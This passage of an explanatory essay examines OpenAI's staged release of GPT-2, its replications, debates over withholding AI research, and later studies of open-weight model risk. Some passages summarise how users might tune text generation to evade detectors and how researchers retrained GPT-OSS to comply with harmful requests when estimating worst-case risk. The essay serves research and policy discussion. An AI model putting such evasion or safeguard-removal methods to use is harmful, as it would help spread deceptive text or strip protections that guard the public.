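Even at 95% accuracy, most of a detector's flags would be wrong if few posts were synthetic. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website, and the detector mislabelled 5% of both human and synthetic posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only about ten human posts, which helps explain why OpenAI thought a deployed detector needed to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

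A weaker detector can still help an investigator examining a whole network of accounts. Researchers at Middlebury tested a detector from Grover, a similar language model built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In a small sample, the detector missed most of the text from the fine-tuned extremist models, but it almost never labelled human writing as synthetic. The researchers argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of a group's posts, experts would have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

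People can also help detect generated text, though they make different mistakes from software. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which readers found generated text harder to recognise when the model chose only from the most likely words. The opposite is true for software, so a user who adjusts GPT-2 to evade a detector may make its text easier for people to spot. In another study, a tool that highlights improbable words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Websites can also look for suspicious behaviour without analysing the text, such as many accounts at one internet address or posts that appear faster than anyone could type.

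OpenAI said it published the largest model's weights partly to improve detection of generated text. In May it had already published 250,000 samples from each version for each of two ways of choosing words, according to its dataset page, so researchers could start work on detectors without the weights. Having the weights let them generate text with other settings, or fine-tune the model, and test detectors on the result. OpenAI acknowledged the risk that a person trying to evade detection could do the same, and could also practise against the detector it had released.

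### The final report's recommendations

By the end of the staged release, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2. The phrase comes from computer security and means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2 and released smaller versions with the same design, so a determined group with enough money could build the largest one itself. Further delay could keep the model from people without those resources, but it could do little to stop the well-funded groups that OpenAI had been least able to monitor.

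This reasoning applies to any laboratory that describes a model in detail but withholds its weights. The more useful the paper is to other researchers, the less protection the laboratory gets from withholding the weights. OpenAI had partly recognised this in February, when it wrote that others could reproduce its results.

For future releases, Solaiman and colleagues recommend that researchers develop a principled way of weighing the harms and benefits of publication, because OpenAI had found it difficult to judge either in advance. They also recommend that researchers from other disciplines and the wider public take part when a system will affect people outside the AI community.

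They also recommend making it easier for outsiders to study a model before its release. OpenAI had negotiated with each partner separately, which took a lot of work. A shared system could vet researchers once and give them access to several models, as some genetics databases do. But every additional partner makes a leak or hack more likely, and private sharing could further disadvantage researchers without large computing budgets.

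Finally, they urge laboratories to talk to one another about unpublished work. The value of holding GPT-2 back depended on whether and how soon a competitor would publish a similar model, which OpenAI did not know before February. Even afterwards, it mostly could not find out how far other groups had got with rebuilding GPT-2. Companies and universities usually keep results private until they publish a paper, and Solaiman and colleagues accept that they often have legitimate reasons.

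## Did holding back GPT-2 achieve anything?

When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, it wanted to delay the spread of a convincing text generator and get AI researchers to discuss what they should publish. The delay lasted about six months, until two students released a comparable model. The decision also provoked a loud discussion, though much of it was about OpenAI's motives.

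### The charge of a publicity stunt

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, called the decision to hold back GPT-2 fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton tweeted that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was, IEEE Spectrum reports. Yann LeCun of Facebook joked that every new human might also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

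Critics faulted OpenAI's handling of the press. According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, so a wave of stories appeared on the same day. Some outlets could also try a demo. Matt Gardner, a researcher in language processing, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. The Next Web also faulted the email for mixing GPT-2 itself with the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI later said it was mainly worried about text generators in general, but by then many headlines had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

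Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the aim was to start a conversation about questions such as who should assess a model's risks. That aim explains why OpenAI wanted coverage, but not why it let journalists try the model before other researchers.

Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, offered a better defence. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, accepted that OpenAI sought publicity, that publicity probably increases a nonprofit's donations, and that outsiders could not know its main motive. He trusted the staff partly because he knew many of them. But he argued that the question they had raised deserved an answer even if they were after money or fame, because some machine-learning research would eventually be useful for serious harm. To him, OpenAI seemed to be the only company laboratory considering this in public.

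Later interviews give some evidence of why OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and quotes a senior OpenAI employee under a pseudonym. The employee said the decision was partly about possible misuse and partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected rapid progress and thought the field should start changing its publishing habits years before it needed to. In January 2019 they also read a Google post that listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a related design. They decided to speak first and frame the discussion themselves.

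The critics were therefore right that OpenAI wanted attention, although the interviews suggest that it wanted much of that attention for the issue. Interviewees have a reason to describe their own motives kindly. Shevlane adds that a laboratory that withholds a model can hardly avoid the charge of seeking attention. To justify its decision, it has to say that the model does something new and powerful, which is also how laboratories claim scientific credit. Many academics already thought that companies received too much credit.

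### Checking the claims, and who could afford to

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, objected there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that withholding a model prevents other researchers from verifying its makers' claims. He conceded that nobody would doubt the GPT-2 results, because OpenAI had earned trust through earlier open work, but he worried that less honest laboratories might follow its example.

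Lowe thought OpenAI had met the usual standard for papers in the field. It had published hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each showcased text had taken, which he had rarely seen other researchers do. He still wanted to know how many opening passages OpenAI had tried before choosing the ones it displayed. The samples let readers judge GPT-2's writing, but nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the full model's tests without the weights.

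Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said holding back GPT-2 hurt students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious groups from rebuilding the model.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated the cost of training a model like GPT-2. He started from the first GPT, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors for a month, at a rental cost of about $50,000. He doubled this to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and a computer for about $20,000 and wait ten months.

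Howard concluded that OpenAI had given the world at least a couple of months to prepare. But a cost of $100,000 would exclude many small organisations and would not deter a foreign government trying to influence an election, which he considered the most likely misuse. He thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to give its targets the same tools. He declined to say whether OpenAI should release the model, because releasing it would bring misuse sooner and withholding it would leave fewer defences.

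Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. They said OpenAI was considering access for vetted researchers. OpenAI later gave access to four university groups, which addressed Anandkumar's objection only for those groups.

### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

Zhang's main argument was that destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, need different remedies from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so governments have to restrict access. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few viewers knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let anyone alter them, but society coped because everyone knew it existed.

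He also thought GPT-2's writing was too poor to be useful to a propagandist. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about unicorns that speak English, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was less worried about long articles than about "astroturfing", or faking popular support for a cause, because a two-line comment does not need to stay consistent for a page. One campaign of fake comments against American net neutrality rules was detected because the comments all had almost the same format, but GPT-2 could word each one differently.

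Zelikman also doubted that public awareness would help as much as it had with photographs. People mostly use pictures to support what they say, but they use language to say it. If readers learn to distrust every comment from a stranger, they avoid being fooled but lose the use of public forums.

The two essays disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay could be sensible for a deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. Zelikman expected someone to publish a copy within a few months and admitted that governments and large companies could build their own. He argued that withholding the model gave lawmakers time to respond and researchers practice on a model whose release mattered fairly little.

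Later experience supports Zelikman's point about short texts. From 2020 OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers and limited the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a pilot study found that these limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

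### Connor Leahy's unreleased copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 model. He said he would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) says he had never worked with Transformers or with TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, before the project. A Google programme for researchers gave him free use of a machine that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained the model on it for about a week. He spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on the project. He collected his own training texts and had to guess at settings that OpenAI had not published, including how it used dropout.

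The copy turned out to be much worse than the original. Leahy had made mistakes in testing it, and OpenAI helped him to compare the two. The scores in Leahy's *Addendum* are for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (passages that require long context) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
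| Penn Treebank (mostly news text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Zelikman gives 99 as the best LAMBADA score before GPT-2, so on that test the copy did no better than older systems. Leahy suspected that even OpenAI's smallest public version produced better text than the copy did.

On 13 June, a week after his announcement, Leahy (2019) decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded him after an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had not. He came to think that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get into the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He called his decision mostly symbolic, though he thought others might have saved computing power by starting from his copy.

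Leahy finished his attempt less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. It failed because of details that OpenAI had kept private, so withholding them had some effect. But he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

### OpenGPT-2

Two master's students at Brown University succeeded in August 2019. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no experience of language modelling either. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, describe the main steps:

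- They took the public code of Grover, the language model whose detector Middlebury had tested, and changed it to train a model in the same way as GPT-2. They kept most of Grover's settings.
- They rebuilt the training data from web pages linked on Reddit, as OpenAI had done. They removed near-duplicates, very short pages and text in other languages. They also removed Wikipedia, because many tests draw on it.
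- They prepared the text with a tool that OpenAI had released alongside its small models.

Training would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices, but Google again provided the computing power free. Howard's estimate had been the same before he allowed for mistakes. The finished model had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test datasets. Gokaslan and Cohen published its weights and the rebuilt dataset.

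The graduate students who recreated GPT-2 gave two reasons for publishing their copy: so many people could recreate the model that keeping theirs private would protect nobody, and large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. They also wanted to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

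Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept a model of this quality from the general public for about six months. OpenAI held back its largest version for more than two months after that, when doing so had little remaining benefit. The delay may have been shorter for governments and companies, since any that rebuilt GPT-2 in the spring of 2019 had no reason to announce it.

Google, which had no part in OpenAI's decision, removed the main obstacle for both teams by paying for their computing. Shevlane argues that staged release works only if everyone else who can build the model also waits, and that AI research is badly organised for this. The papers at one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing.

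### Who copied OpenAI's caution?

Solaiman and colleagues name several groups that took a similar approach in 2019:

- **The Grover team** released its model in steps, studied who might misuse it and discussed the findings with OpenAI.
- **Salesforce**, a business software company, released its language model CTRL together with an analysis of how such models might affect society. It was trying out a review process based on work by the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and nonprofits.
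- **Hugging Face** kept some of its own language models private and published material on the limits of chatbots alongside a release.

Only the Grover team did something close to staged release, and OpenGPT-2 was built on the code it made public. Salesforce copied the practice of considering the consequences first, but published its model. These examples come from OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that others were following. We also can't tell from them what these groups would have done without GPT-2.

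### What the delay and the discussion achieved

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not prove either that the release was safe or that the delay had prevented misuse.

OpenAI had watched public forums but could not see what people did with GPT-2 on their own computers. It saw far more once customers had to use GPT-3 through its servers. By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected or had thought would be rare. Some promoted dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies. These cases show that OpenAI's early predictions about misuse were a poor guide to what to look for. They don't show that people misused GPT-2 in the same ways, because GPT-3 was a much stronger model.

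Whether the release was safe depends on how people used the weights after November 2019. Altman and Brundage both wrote about GPT-2 years later, and neither named a serious harm it caused. That is good evidence that no disaster occurred, but small spam campaigns could have gone unnoticed.

The delay prevented misuse only if somebody wanted the largest model for a harmful purpose, found the smaller ones inadequate and could not build a copy. OpenAI reported no such case. If the model was harmless in November, it was probably harmless in February, unless the warnings and detectors produced in between reduced the danger. OpenAI considered its own detector too inaccurate to use alone. The delay is easier to defend as a precaution against a risk that nobody could measure at the time, though most researchers had to wait for the model or build their own copy.

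OpenAI had more success in prompting discussion. The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Eric Jang tweeted that a debate about malicious use would by itself make the experiment worthwhile, as reproduced by Packt Hub. Within weeks Howard, Zhang, Zelikman and Lowe had all published serious arguments, and Lowe had proposed a workshop and a safety checklist for authors. The debate also led at least one researcher, Leahy, to change his mind and withhold his model, although the model was weak and he gave up little by withholding it.

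The Next Web was less impressed, complaining that researchers spent their time arguing about exaggerated news coverage and that the public got a false idea of what AI could do. OpenAI's press briefing contributed to both problems.

### Altman's verdict in 2026

In April 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure how they would affect society. He called this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, but said it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive systems to the public and learning from how people use them.

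The absence of any known disaster supports the word "misplaced". Zhang also deserves credit for arguing from GPT-2's samples, in February 2019, that they were too poor to be misused directly. But OpenAI had said it was unsure, rather than predicting a disaster, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never arrives. Looking back in 2024, Clark wrote that forecasters struggle to judge how severe a technology's effects will be, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify present policies (quoted in Willison, 2024).

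Altman's claim about iterative deployment is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote a year earlier. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) presented GPT-2 as an example of the opposite approach. It said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore treated weak systems with "outsized caution" as practice. It also said that the company adopted iterative deployment after coming to expect gradual progress.

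Brundage, who had helped plan GPT-2's release and had since left the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He replied that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden jump (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He considered this fully consistent with iterative deployment.

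Shevlane's interviews mostly support Brundage. The senior employee did describe GPT-2 as practice for later, more important decisions, but expected those decisions to result from fast, continuing progress. Altman's 2026 account is also closer to Brundage's than to the company's 2025 statement, since Altman traces the current method to GPT-2.

With GPT-2, OpenAI studied the weaker versions before it released the strongest, whereas under iterative deployment it releases a system partly to find out what the risks are. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's would.

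Brundage's larger concern was that OpenAI would use the GPT-2 story to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. Calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" could encourage that. But in the same statement, Altman promises to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax restrictions as evidence comes in, which fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

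## When does withholding research reduce harm?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it could not say how much harm a release would cause or how soon someone would build a copy. Any laboratory that considers withholding its work faces the same unknowns. In principle, withholding reduces harm if publication would help attackers more than defenders and the attackers could not easily get the same knowledge elsewhere. But it also prevents everyone else from using the work. Researchers set out most of the arguments between 2017 and 2020, and have since tried to measure the added risk of models that anyone can download.

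### Bostrom on the race to advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the near future from the period just before someone builds superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). He favoured openness in the near future. Ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy, so sharing them lets more people benefit. He made exceptions for some applications, such as code for autonomous weapons.

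Close to superintelligence, he thought that openness about science and code could be dangerous. His argument has four steps:

1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, so more groups will be close to the lead.
2. Keeping an advanced system under control may require extra work at the end, or safeguards that make the system less capable.
3. A developer with rivals close behind would lose its lead by accepting that delay or handicap.
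4. If there are many rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

The control work might take six months, for example, or a safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer could accept either handicap if it had a long lead, but not in a close race.

How much a published method helps other groups catch up depends on how scarce computing power is. Training a leading system is so expensive that most groups would remain far behind even with the method. Publication can still help the few companies that have the money, and they are the ones most likely to race.

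Bostrom also argued that openness could speed up AI and leave less time for safety research. He gave this less weight because he expected small increases in openness to speed up progress only modestly.

But openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Musk gave this as his reason for founding OpenAI, and he hoped that if everyone had powerful AI, nobody could dominate. Bostrom doubted that multiple AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from shared code might all have the same flaw. He considered openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else.

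A laboratory could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had suggested in his 2016 email. Bostrom saw the drawback that a policy the laboratory can reverse doesn't assure competitors that they will share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. Competitors who trust that they will share in them have less reason to cut corners on safety.

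### Why researchers disagree about restraint

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) dealt with nearer dangers, such as criminals and hostile governments using AI that might exist within five years. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, later helped plan the release of GPT-2.

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use it for both good and harmful ends. If researchers publish everything by default, they therefore equip attackers as well as everyone else. Computer security and biology already had ways to limit this, and Brundage and colleagues wanted AI researchers to consider borrowing some of them:

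- assessing the risks before publishing in areas of special concern, such as attacks on computer systems
- letting people use a capability through a central service without giving them the code
- sharing dangerous results only with trusted organisations that meet security standards and perhaps accept inspections

Withholding research is unlikely to stop every attacker, since a well-funded group can steal code. But the less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce its work, so withholding should work better against less capable attackers.

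Whittlestone and Ovadya found the conflict between openness and caution within a single document, the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles calls for restricting access to AI when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety. Another calls for AI research to remain "open and accessible to all". They suggest that people who disagree about which should prevail usually differ in one of three beliefs:

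- **Risks.** Some people worry most about misuse, and others about a few rich companies and countries controlling AI.
- **Efficacy.** Some expect a delay to give defenders time to prepare. Others expect another group to publish the same thing soon anyway.
- **Future needs.** If much more dangerous systems are coming soon, researchers should practise restraint now, even with harmless ones.

Leahy withheld his attempted copy of GPT-2 with future systems in mind, while Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs because they doubted that restraint would work. They could make these decisions without judging how dangerous GPT-2 was. Events have since settled much of the disagreement about future needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected.

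Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a laboratory can often reduce a risk without keeping everything secret, because it can choose what to release, when, and to whom.

### Attackers, defenders and the "Goldilocks zone"

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing a piece of research causes more misuse than it prevents. They left out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A laboratory could therefore accept their analysis and still publish research that increases misuse overall, if those benefits are large enough.

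How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they could get the knowledge some other way and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

Each part of a release helps a different group of people, those who can use it but would not have produced it themselves. A new idea helps skilled people who would not have thought of it, code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

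Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it prompts more people to look for a solution, and if a good solution exists and can spread quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that there is often no such solution to the misuse of AI because it tends to exploit social habits. In one 2019 case, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that they can't easily give up.

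Software that detects AI-generated material is only a partial remedy. When the Grover team filtered out the fake news articles that their detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Detecting a fake voice might also require a company to monitor ordinary telephone calls. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who may discover the problem without anyone else's paper.

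Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws. They reasoned from a few examples and did not count cases, so the fraction could be small or large.

They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for setting a norm, because if every laboratory relies on the excuse, all of them publish and the prediction comes true. The rule is less helpful to a laboratory whose competitors have already decided to publish. If that laboratory withholds its research, it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm, unless its example persuades others.

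### Lessons from computer security and biology

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed language from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that attackers would find out anyway and that secrecy was no defence.

| Knowledge | What defenders can do with it | What this implies for publication |
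|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | The maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet | Usually publish, after giving the maker time |
| A way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Owners must replace locks one by one | More caution |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible | Depends on the virus |
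| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Almost nothing, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a shelter | Keep secret |

Computer security researchers can disclose a lot because a patch removes the flaw completely and attackers have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves. This reasoning fails for a text generator like GPT-2. OpenAI had no software maker to warn, because the "flaw" was that people believe what they read, and there was no fixed date after which the danger would be over.

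The analogy works much better when the AI is a tool for finding flaws in software, because software makers can patch what it finds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. Attackers can use similar tools, so the benefit of openness depends partly on whether defenders find the flaws first and whether users install the patches.

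Biology is a better guide when there is no reliable remedy. HIV still has no vaccine, so instructions for making a comparable virus would help an attacker far more than a doctor. If scientists could develop a treatment quickly, publishing might be safer. Specialist organisations also classify microorganisms by how dangerous they are, which helps biologists decide how to handle them.

AI researchers would find such a classification hard to copy. A virus has fairly predictable effects, while a new training method could improve both medical software and hacking tools. Brundage and colleagues add that biologists restrict very few papers, so the restrictions do little harm to their field. Restrictions on general AI methods could affect far more research.

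Biology also has physical obstacles that software lacks. An attacker who has read how to make a virus still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, whereas someone with a model's weights needs only computers to run it. The physical obstacles remain even if the attacker uses the model to make a biological weapon. Governments can strengthen them, for instance by having companies check orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences.

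### The case against withholding

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides alone what the model may do and who may use it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues object to giving a few companies this power over a technology that increasingly shapes how people get information. Some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop considered such concentration of power the greatest threat from AI. If many products rely on one company's model, a single flaw can also affect them all. Open weights let people build more varied systems, but they only partly solve this problem. Products built on a popular downloadable model also inherit its flaws, and its maker cannot force anyone to install a correction.

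Withholding also reduces outside scrutiny. Bostrom thought that developers could fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because feedback on its abilities is more objective. Independent researchers would help correct this optimism. Kapoor and colleagues add that outsiders, including people from the groups most affected, have often found harms in digital technology that developers missed. Some of this research requires access to the model's weights, and some also requires the training data.

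The hardest objection to answer is that the company deciding whether to publish may profit from secrecy, which gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger. Brundage and colleagues wrote that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" when the real motive is competition, and asked laboratories to state their reasons publicly. They also noted that AI researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property.

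Whittlestone and Ovadya propose that established procedures and institutions should govern decisions about whether to release research, so that a laboratory could not withhold its work just by citing the risk of misuse. This would also help counter the opposite bias, since a company that gains users by releasing its model weights has an incentive to judge the risk small.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how these considerations interact. Suppose that a laboratory has a new model and expects someone else to publish an equivalent one after a certain number of months. Until then, withholding prevents some harm but also costs the public some benefits and some research on defences. The net gain from withholding is:

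months until replication × (extra harm per month − benefit lost per month − defensive research lost per month)

The numbers below are invented and are in arbitrary points. As a rough guide to replication time, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models have consistently been 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The students who copied GPT-2 took about six months.

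| Case | Months until replication | Extra harm if released | Benefit lost if withheld | Defensive research lost if withheld | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 10 | 4 | 3 | +18 |
| Slower replication | 12 | 10 | 4 | 3 | +36 |
| Half the harm | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −12 |
| More defensive research lost | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | −12 |

The decision depends on whether the extra harm per month is larger than the two monthly losses combined. Halving the harm reverses the decision, while doubling the replication time only doubles the gain.

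The extra harm is usually the hardest number to estimate. Ten points a month might represent a 1% monthly chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 points of harm. If the true chance is 0.5%, the expected harm is only five points a month, and the laboratory should release the model. Two careful people could still disagree about the risk after a year without a disaster, because such a year has a probability of about 89% if the monthly chance is 1% and 94% if it is 0.5%.

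If withholding also does a fixed amount of harm, such as a lasting loss of trust, whether it reduces harm overall can depend on how long replication takes. With a fixed harm of 20 points, withholding results in a net loss of 2 points if a copy appears after 6 months, but a net gain of 16 if it takes 12.

Time also matters if defenders can use it. Suppose the laboratory gives early access to trusted partners, who need eight months to build a defence that cuts the extra harm from 10 points a month to 4. Withholding then gains 3 points a month for eight months and loses 3 points a month afterwards. The laboratory should therefore release the model when the defence is ready, much as someone who finds a software flaw waits for the patch before publishing it. If the laboratory waits the full 12 months for a copy to appear, it gains 12 points in total instead of 24.

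The Chinese company Z.AI also released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The calculation leaves out concentrated power, which builds up over years and is hard to express in points per month. It also treats releasing and withholding as equally final, although only the release of weights is irreversible. That difference favours waiting if better evidence about the harm is likely to arrive soon.

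### How much risk do open weights add?

The relevant harm is only the extra harm beyond what attackers could already do with other models, a search engine or a textbook. Researchers call this marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for assessing it. An analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open weights would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

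Kapoor and colleagues applied this standard to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams. In most cases the studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This gap in the evidence did not show that open weights were safe. Several of the paper's contributors worked for organisations that release open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

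Before OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025, it tried to measure how much harm the model could do if misused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that testing the model as released would miss the main danger, because attackers can retrain it. They therefore trained versions of the larger GPT-OSS model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared these versions with other models.

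- **Biology.** The altered model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, but usually by a small margin. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests.
- **Hacking.** Extra training barely helped. In simulated computer networks, neither GPT-OSS nor o3 completed a single attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that GPT-OSS might add a little biological risk but did not substantially advance what attackers could do. They had not given the competing open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated GPT-OSS's relative danger. But a determined attacker with better data and tools might get more out of the model than the researchers did. Most of the tests measured harmless related skills, such as finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release.

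This reassurance is temporary. By July 2025 OpenAI was already treating a stronger closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable in biology, which it defines as able to give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at less than a year and shrinking. If the same lag applies to biological skills, comparable open-weight models were due by mid-2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS already scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

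Developers can also try to remove the danger and still release the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which models trained on data filtered of harmful material resisted malicious retraining ten times more effectively than models with safeguards added later. OpenAI tried a milder measure with GPT-OSS, roughly halving the amount of some biology-related training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without that reduction. Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information in a request.

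Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in judging each release by its marginal risk. Every new model can look acceptable compared with the last one while the total risk keeps growing. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 5%, the total would rise by 63% without anyone having approved an increase of that size. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well.

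The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends stricter limits for open weights than for closed models, because the developer gives up control of the model. It proposes judging a model by the most a well-funded attacker could get it to do after retraining, and also considering how well prepared society is. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next.

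Shevlane and Dafoe would object on principle to judging a release by its marginal risk. They reject the defence that a publication adds little to what is already available, for the same reason that they reject "somebody else will publish it". Yet a laboratory cannot undo earlier releases, and withholding a model that adds almost nothing to them protects almost nobody. A single developer can use marginal risk to judge what its own release would change today, but a limit on total risk has to bind all the developers who could exceed it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that commercial and geopolitical competition discourages developers from holding back alone.

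## Did the field agree on new publication rules?

AI researchers never agreed on common rules for releasing models, and nobody with authority over the whole field decided which models, data or code a laboratory should publish. Between 2020 and 2022, conferences began asking authors to consider what harm their work might do, and several companies published principles for offering language models as a service. Laws in the European Union and California have since made developers of large models disclose some information.

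### What researchers said they wanted

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that agreement was possible. A strong majority of respondents thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harm before publishing it, and few wanted to make sharing trained models compulsory.

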